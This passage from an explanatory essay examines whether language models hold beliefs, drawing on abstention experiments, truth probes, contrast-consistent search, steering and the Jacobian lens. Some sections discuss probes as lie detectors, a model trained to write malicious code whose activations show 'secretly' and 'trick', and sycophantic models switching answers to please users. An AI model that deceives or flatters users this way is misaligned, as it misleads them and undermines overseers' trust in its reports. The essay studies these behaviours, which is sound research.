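A model should answer only if its confidence is above about 91% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, and above about 99% when the penalty is 100. But the models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. On a very difficult exam with penalties of 10 or more, only 18% of DeepSeek V3.2's choices about whether to answer were right given its stated confidence, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. Telling the models to use their confidence made hardly any difference.

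Wang and colleagues then had a program decide when to abstain, using the model's stated confidence. This improved DeepSeek V3.2's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.80 to −0.12. They take such gains as a sign that the models had useful information but failed to act on it. However, abstaining on every question would have scored 0, better than any of the corrected scores on that exam, so much of the gain may have come from answering fewer questions.

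The experiment still shows that payoffs hardly affected these choices, whereas the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study followed payoffs closely. The type of choice may explain the difference. Smolin and Wilder gave models two definite options in questions about a patient or a player, with payoffs that favoured acting even at low probabilities. Wang and colleagues asked models to decline to answer, which goes against models' strong tendency to answer. A model's belief may therefore guide one kind of decision and have no effect on another, so evidence from bets about patients doesn't automatically apply to other behaviour.

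### What else the number could be

A number that predicts many of a model's answers might measure readiness to act rather than degree of belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The models weren't told about the decision until after they had rated their confidence. The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. For ratings on a labelled scale, the median difference was 0.13 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, compared with 0.02 for confidence computed from token probabilities. After Kumaran statistically removed what the ratings shared with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but hardly predicted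 correctness.

In the kidney cases, z could likewise be a general sense that something ought to be done about the patient. That explanation fits the scientific cases less well, because the model has to choose between condition A and condition B, and neither option amounts to doing nothing. To test it, researchers could add decisions in which the action is appropriate if the patient does not have the disease, such as telling the patient that no test is necessary. As z rises, the model should take these actions less often if z reflects a belief that the patient has the disease, and more often if z reflects only a readiness to act.

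The number might also measure how difficult a case is. Difficulty alone can't predict which way a model will decide, since an easy case may be a clear "yes" or a clear "no". But only 18% of the patients in the kidney test cases had the disease, so the easy cases are mostly healthy people, and a patient who seems hard to judge is more likely than average to be ill. A measure of difficulty could therefore look like a measure of belief in these cases. It would do much worse in Werewolf, where the true answer was "yes" in 48% of the test cases.

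A shared rule of thumb is harder to rule out. Suppose a model thought that older patients were more likely to have kidney disease and ignored the rest of the profile. All 16 answers would rise with age, and z would predict them very well. Transfer to other fields would not expose the rule, because Smolin and Wilder infer z separately for each case, and the model could use another crude rule for Werewolf. But a model that relies on a crude rule could still have beliefs about the disease, just as a person who judges illness by age alone has beliefs, though poorly founded ones, about who is ill. A more serious possibility is that the model has a belief about the patient's age but none about the disease. Researchers could test for this by changing one detail at a time, such as adding a laboratory result that excludes kidney disease in an old patient, and checking whether all the answers change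 together.

### Beyond single decisions

Smolin and Wilder used only problems that have a yes-or-no unknown and end after one decision, and they name longer tasks as an important next step. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a longer task in which a small model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a grid, collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation, and they inferred its preferences from its moves. After the model had reasoned, the inferred preferences predicted 45% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

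Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs. With reasoning, the model lost about two-fifths less value by acting against them, although the probes recovered its position less accurately afterwards. Okcu and colleagues gave the model the full grid at every step and no record of earlier steps, so even this task does not test whether a belief lasts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between beliefs and actions in strategic games. The gap remains when the researchers use beliefs the models stated in words, so misreading the models' internals cannot fully explain it.

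### Prediction without representation

A spreadsheet could calculate each patient's risk of kidney disease from the profile, report it and compare it with 13 thresholds. That risk would perfectly predict all its answers, and each decision would switch from "no" to "yes" exactly once as the risk rose. Few people would say the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. It would fail the study as a whole because it couldn't read the transcript of a Werewolf game, but a collection of such calculators, one for each field, would pass.

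An interpretationist can argue that a system which handles enough fields, framings and unfamiliar instructions is best explained as having beliefs, whatever is inside it. On the representational account, the predictions do not settle whether the model has a single state that stands for the patient's illness or works out each answer separately from the same profile. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. But their method makes the representational claim easier to test. If a model has an internal state that serves as its belief about a patient, that state should vary with z from case to case, and changing it should shift all 16 answers together.

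## What internal states can settle

If one internal state serves as a model's belief about a patient, a researcher who found that state could read the belief directly, without collecting bets or checking statements for contradictions. Researchers usually try to do this with a probe. On the representational account, a good probe would measure the belief itself, whereas tests of a model's outputs measure only its effects. But it is hard to establish that a probe is good. One well-known method for doing so itself relies on consistency, and it has the same problem as a solver checking statements.

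### How a probe works

A researcher feeds the model a list of true and false statements and records the activations at one layer. These usually come from the end of each sentence, because later tokens receive information from earlier ones but not the reverse. A linear probe turns the recorded numbers, h, into a single number between 0 and 1:

probe(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w·h means that the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence itself. With activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the sum is 2.5 and the output is 0.92. Training adjusts w and b until the output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

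Language models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, so a probe has enough weights to fit a small set of labels by chance. Researchers therefore test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject. Azaria and Mitchell did this in 2023 with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained probes on five subjects, tested them on the sixth, and reported fairly high accuracy.

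### Information and use

A probe's high accuracy shows that the model's activations contain information that predicts whether a statement is true, but not that the model uses that information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast prices very well by reversing every tip, so the tips are informative, but the uncle believes the tips as he gives them and buys shares based on them.

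A probe is trained to reduce its own errors in predicting the labels, so it will use any information in the model's internal states that helps it do that. An output of 0.92 from the probe is therefore not necessarily the model's credence.

To test for use, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output, as in the example of the umbrella and the newspaper. The test needs a control, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

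### What happened when researchers added "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model, and then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true. The ranges below cover three layers near the end of the model.

| Test sentences | Training sentences | Accuracy, facts | Accuracy, companies |
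|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | Other subjects, without "not" | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Other subjects, without "not" | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All subjects, plus negations from one other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly 40–60%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The first probes did better than that but worse than guessing, so they had probably learned something close to whether the sentence would be true without the "not".

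Later work has made this failure look less damaging. Bürger and colleagues (2024) argued that it occurs because models represent truth in two dimensions instead of one. Suppose that one number in the activations records whether a sentence is true, and another records whether it would be true without its "not". The two numbers always agree on sentences without negation and are always opposed on negated ones, so a probe trained only on sentences without negation could track either number. Training on both kinds of sentence separates them.

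Levinstein and Herrmann did add negated sentences to the training data, and the probes still performed poorly. But they added only 550 to about 16,000 others, roughly 3% of the total, and they looked only at the last few layers, which may mainly serve to choose the next word. Model size may also matter. In a comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher reported that probes generalised better to new kinds of statement in larger LLaMA-2 models.

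Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes from a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B on statements about definitions, observable facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and did well on the other four kinds, but they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

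Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every subject and others for only one. A probe trained on a single subject captures a mixture of them, so it may fail on other subjects even though a more general direction exists. A probe trained on all the data together found such a direction.

### Searching for a consistent feature

Supervised probes need statements with known labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without them in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs made up of a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻, and looks for a feature of the activations that treats them as opposites. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two sentences, training minimises the average of

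(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could do this by giving 0.5 to every sentence, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
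| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The outputs 0.6 and 0.4 obey the laws of probability, but training pushes them towards 0.99 and 0.01 however unsure the model is. The method can therefore find at most yes-or-no beliefs, not credences. The last two rows also have the same loss despite giving opposite verdicts, because nothing in the formula favours the true member of a pair.

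Burns and colleagues reported accuracy of over 80% on many data sets. Their best model reached 84.8%, but GPT-J, the only one with the same basic design as today's chatbots, reached 62.1%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was very low, but the accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The worst possible result is 50%, since a researcher can always swap the labels "true" and "false". At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. It had learned to detect negation, which is perfectly consistent but unrelated to truth. The method rescales the activations of each group of sentences to remove this difference, but that step did not work on these data.

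Disguising the "not" better would not solve the underlying problem. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of the affirmative sentence, such as having an even number of letters. If it gave x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the sentence had the property, and the reverse when it didn't, both losses would be zero for every pair. Training will therefore find truth only if truth stands out more clearly in the activations than other such properties do. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) also argued that features other than a model's knowledge satisfy the constraint. A solver faces the same difficulty with statements that the probe faces with activations. A researcher who trusts a probe because its readings are consistent is still using the consistency proxy.

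### More constraints

One response is to ask for more than opposite verdicts on a pair. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, did this for problems with a single correct answer. They had a model write several solutions to a problem, added "This is a true answer" or "This is a false answer" to each, and trained a small network on the resulting activations. The network had to satisfy three rules without any labels:

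- exactly one of the two assertions about a solution is correct;
- solutions that reach the same final answer get the same score;
- exactly one of the different final answers is correct.

The last rule, that the scores should add up to 1, prevents the trick that defeated contrast-consistent search. Suppose the solutions contain five different answers and the network gives a score of 1 to every sentence that ends in "true answer". The scores then add up to 5, and the penalty is (5 − 1)² = 16. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, the network tended to score sentences this way.

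With all three rules, the verifier was on average 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among the solutions and reached about 95% of the accuracy of a version trained on correct answers. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems for which each method chose the right answer.

| Model | Majority vote | Verifier, scores added up | Verifier, highest single score | Trained on correct answers |
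|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 50.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 80.0 | 70.6 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 | 91.4 | 83.5 | 92.1 |

The better version adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so an answer still gains from being frequent. The version that takes only the highest score for each answer did worse than the vote for two of the three models, and about as well on average over all the tests. A good part of the verifier's success therefore comes from counting votes. The verifier also leaves the model unchanged and only selects among its answers, so the results are evidence about what information the internal states hold, not about whether the model uses it. The third rule applies only where exactly one of the answers is right, so it would not help with unrelated statements about towers, treaties and medicines.

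### Changing the state

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* tests both information and use. The study trained linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the units that perform self-attention within a layer, and judged the results by the four criteria for belief-like representations. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. If that is right, a state can guide a model's behaviour even though its readings for related statements partly conflict, as Cherniak's minimal condition would lead us to expect of any real believer.

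Ying and colleagues found that the directions best for reading a model's internal states are not always the ones that matter for its behaviour. They extracted a general truth direction and 14 specific ones from Llama 3.1 8B, shifted the model's internal states along each while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. The specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in its logarithm), while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

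These effects are small, and they mostly changed the model's confidence rather than turning wrong answers into right ones. The comparison is also a little unfair to the general direction, because Ying and colleagues fitted it partly to examples of flattery, while the test questions were purely factual. Still, the general direction separated true from false almost everywhere but did not make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a sum of the specific directions, useful to an observer but with no role of its own in the model.

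Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a model can carry information without using it in its answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the soccer direction was strongly active. When they swapped it for the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

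They repeated this with languages, animals and other categories, 14 in all, and the exchange moved the new item into the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part made up of lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Exchanging the small part succeeded in 59% of trials and exchanging the remainder in 5%, although they had scaled both changes to the same size. A probe could therefore identify a concept from the larger part of its representation and miss almost everything that controls the answer.

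The same tool could show whether a model in Luo and colleagues' guessing game had chosen a number before anyone asked. However, these experiments identify concepts rather than claims. The concept "Paris" may be active whether a model believes the Eiffel Tower is there, denies it, or is thinking about the Louvre.

### When the reading and the answer disagree

Burns and colleagues found that their probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, so the probes and the answers must sometimes have disagreed. Kevin Liu and colleagues named such disagreements in the title of a 2023 paper, *Cognitive Dissonance*. For example, a model might answer "no" when a user asks whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, while a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the statement that it is safe.

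The model may be lying. If so, the disagreement between its answer and the reading of its internal states should depend on who is asking and what goal the model has been given. Choices the user never learns about should follow the reading rather than the answer. The internal states may also show signs of concealment. In a model trained to write malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" among the active concepts.

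The probe may also be wrong about what the model believes. It may have learned to detect something like "most people think so", or it may have combined information that the model never combined. So a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers doesn't prove that the model knew better. If the probe's reading changes when the researcher rewords the statement or puts it in the style of an encyclopaedia, the problem is more likely to be in the probe.

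The model may also have no single belief about the medicine. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage set in the past. When they asked it to predict the next word, its prediction fitted the tense, but "past" was not among the concepts it was ready to report. The concept appeared when they asked about the time of the events. So information can shape one kind of output and be missing from another. Probe readings also depend on the conversation. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that text which conflicts with a model's stored knowledge changes its representation of truth more than text which agrees with it. A probe therefore reads the state of one instance of a model, and another instance may give a different reading for the same sentence. On a dispositional account, a model in this condition is an in-between case, and there may be no further fact about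 what it believes.

Ying and colleagues' experiments on flattery show how hard it can be to choose among these explanations. They first asked a model science questions without any context, then asked again as a user who preferred a different answer and claimed, for example, to have a doctorate in mathematics. They took the model's first answer to be its belief, so they counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths were poor at detecting these lies. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes scored 0.74 before chat tuning and 0.62 afterwards.

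The probes may have missed the lies, or there may have been none to detect. If the model accepted the user's answer, it was not lying, just as someone who changes her mind because a mathematician disagrees with her is not lying. However, a probe trained on these cases could tell the changed answers from the unchanged ones almost perfectly, so the activations do differ. They might encode that the new answer is false, or only that the model is deferring to somebody. A follow-up task that depends on the right answer and not on the user's approval would help distinguish these possibilities.

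### Checking a probe against answers we already trust

Researchers test a probe by comparing its readings with answers they already trust, so they can check it only on settled questions. A probe that detects whether experts accept a claim and one that detects whether the model believes it will both do very well on those questions. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a probe's readings are reliable on disputed questions or suspected lies, where they matter most.

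Selecting probes by accuracy can favour a probe that tracks the truth over one that tracks the model's beliefs. If a model has false beliefs about 50 of 1,000 labelled statements, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 95%. Another probe, which inferred the truth from information that the model doesn't use, might score 98% and be selected instead. Using the model's own answers as labels avoids this mistake, but then the probe can hardly serve as an independent check on those answers.

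One reply is that causal tests do not depend on labels in the same way. If a researcher shifts an internal state and the model's advice, bets and travel bookings all change as they would if it had changed its mind, then the state functions as a belief, whether or not the belief is true. This reasoning is still circular, though less directly. The researcher needs assumptions about the model's goals to predict how a change of mind would affect its behavior, because an honest model and a deceptive one would respond differently to the same shift. She tests those assumptions against the model's outputs.

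Agreement among methods also helps, especially when the methods make different mistakes. Early thermometer makers had no trusted thermometer to compare theirs with, but they could compare instruments filled with different fluids. Suppose two methods are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a matching verdict multiplies the odds that it is correct by 4 × 4 = 16. If the second method repeats every mistake of the first, the factor is only 4. Two probes may make nearly all the same mistakes. Ying and colleagues compared a probe's direction with that of a probe trained on another data set. After adjusting for how much the activations vary along each direction, they could predict almost perfectly from the similarity how well the first probe would do on that data set. Probes that agree may simply have found the same direction. A probe and a latent belief inferred from bets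 have less in common, so their agreement would count for more.

Researchers can also create cases in which they know what the model ought to believe, for example by implanting facts through training. According to the forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, such training makes it harder to separate true statements from false ones in general with a linear probe, so a probe that worked on the original model needs testing again.

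*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) avoids the need for trusted answers by using sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its state. Suppose it emits "x" 80% of the time in state A and 20% of the time in state B. If both states were equally likely beforehand, one "x" raises the probability of A to 0.8. The correct credence at every point can be calculated without asking the language model. After ordinary language models had processed thousands of these symbols, linear probes could recover the correct credences from their activations.

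The study also compared these readings with what a probe would find if the models tracked only the next symbol's probabilities. Two hidden states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols, so a model that tracked only the next symbol's probabilities would not need to distinguish them. In one process, no linear probe could distinguish the credences from the next-symbol probabilities, and there the probes correctly showed no advantage for the credences. These are the best-controlled readings of something like a credence, but they concern the state of an artificial machine. For a question such as whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, nobody can calculate what the model's credence should be, given its training text.
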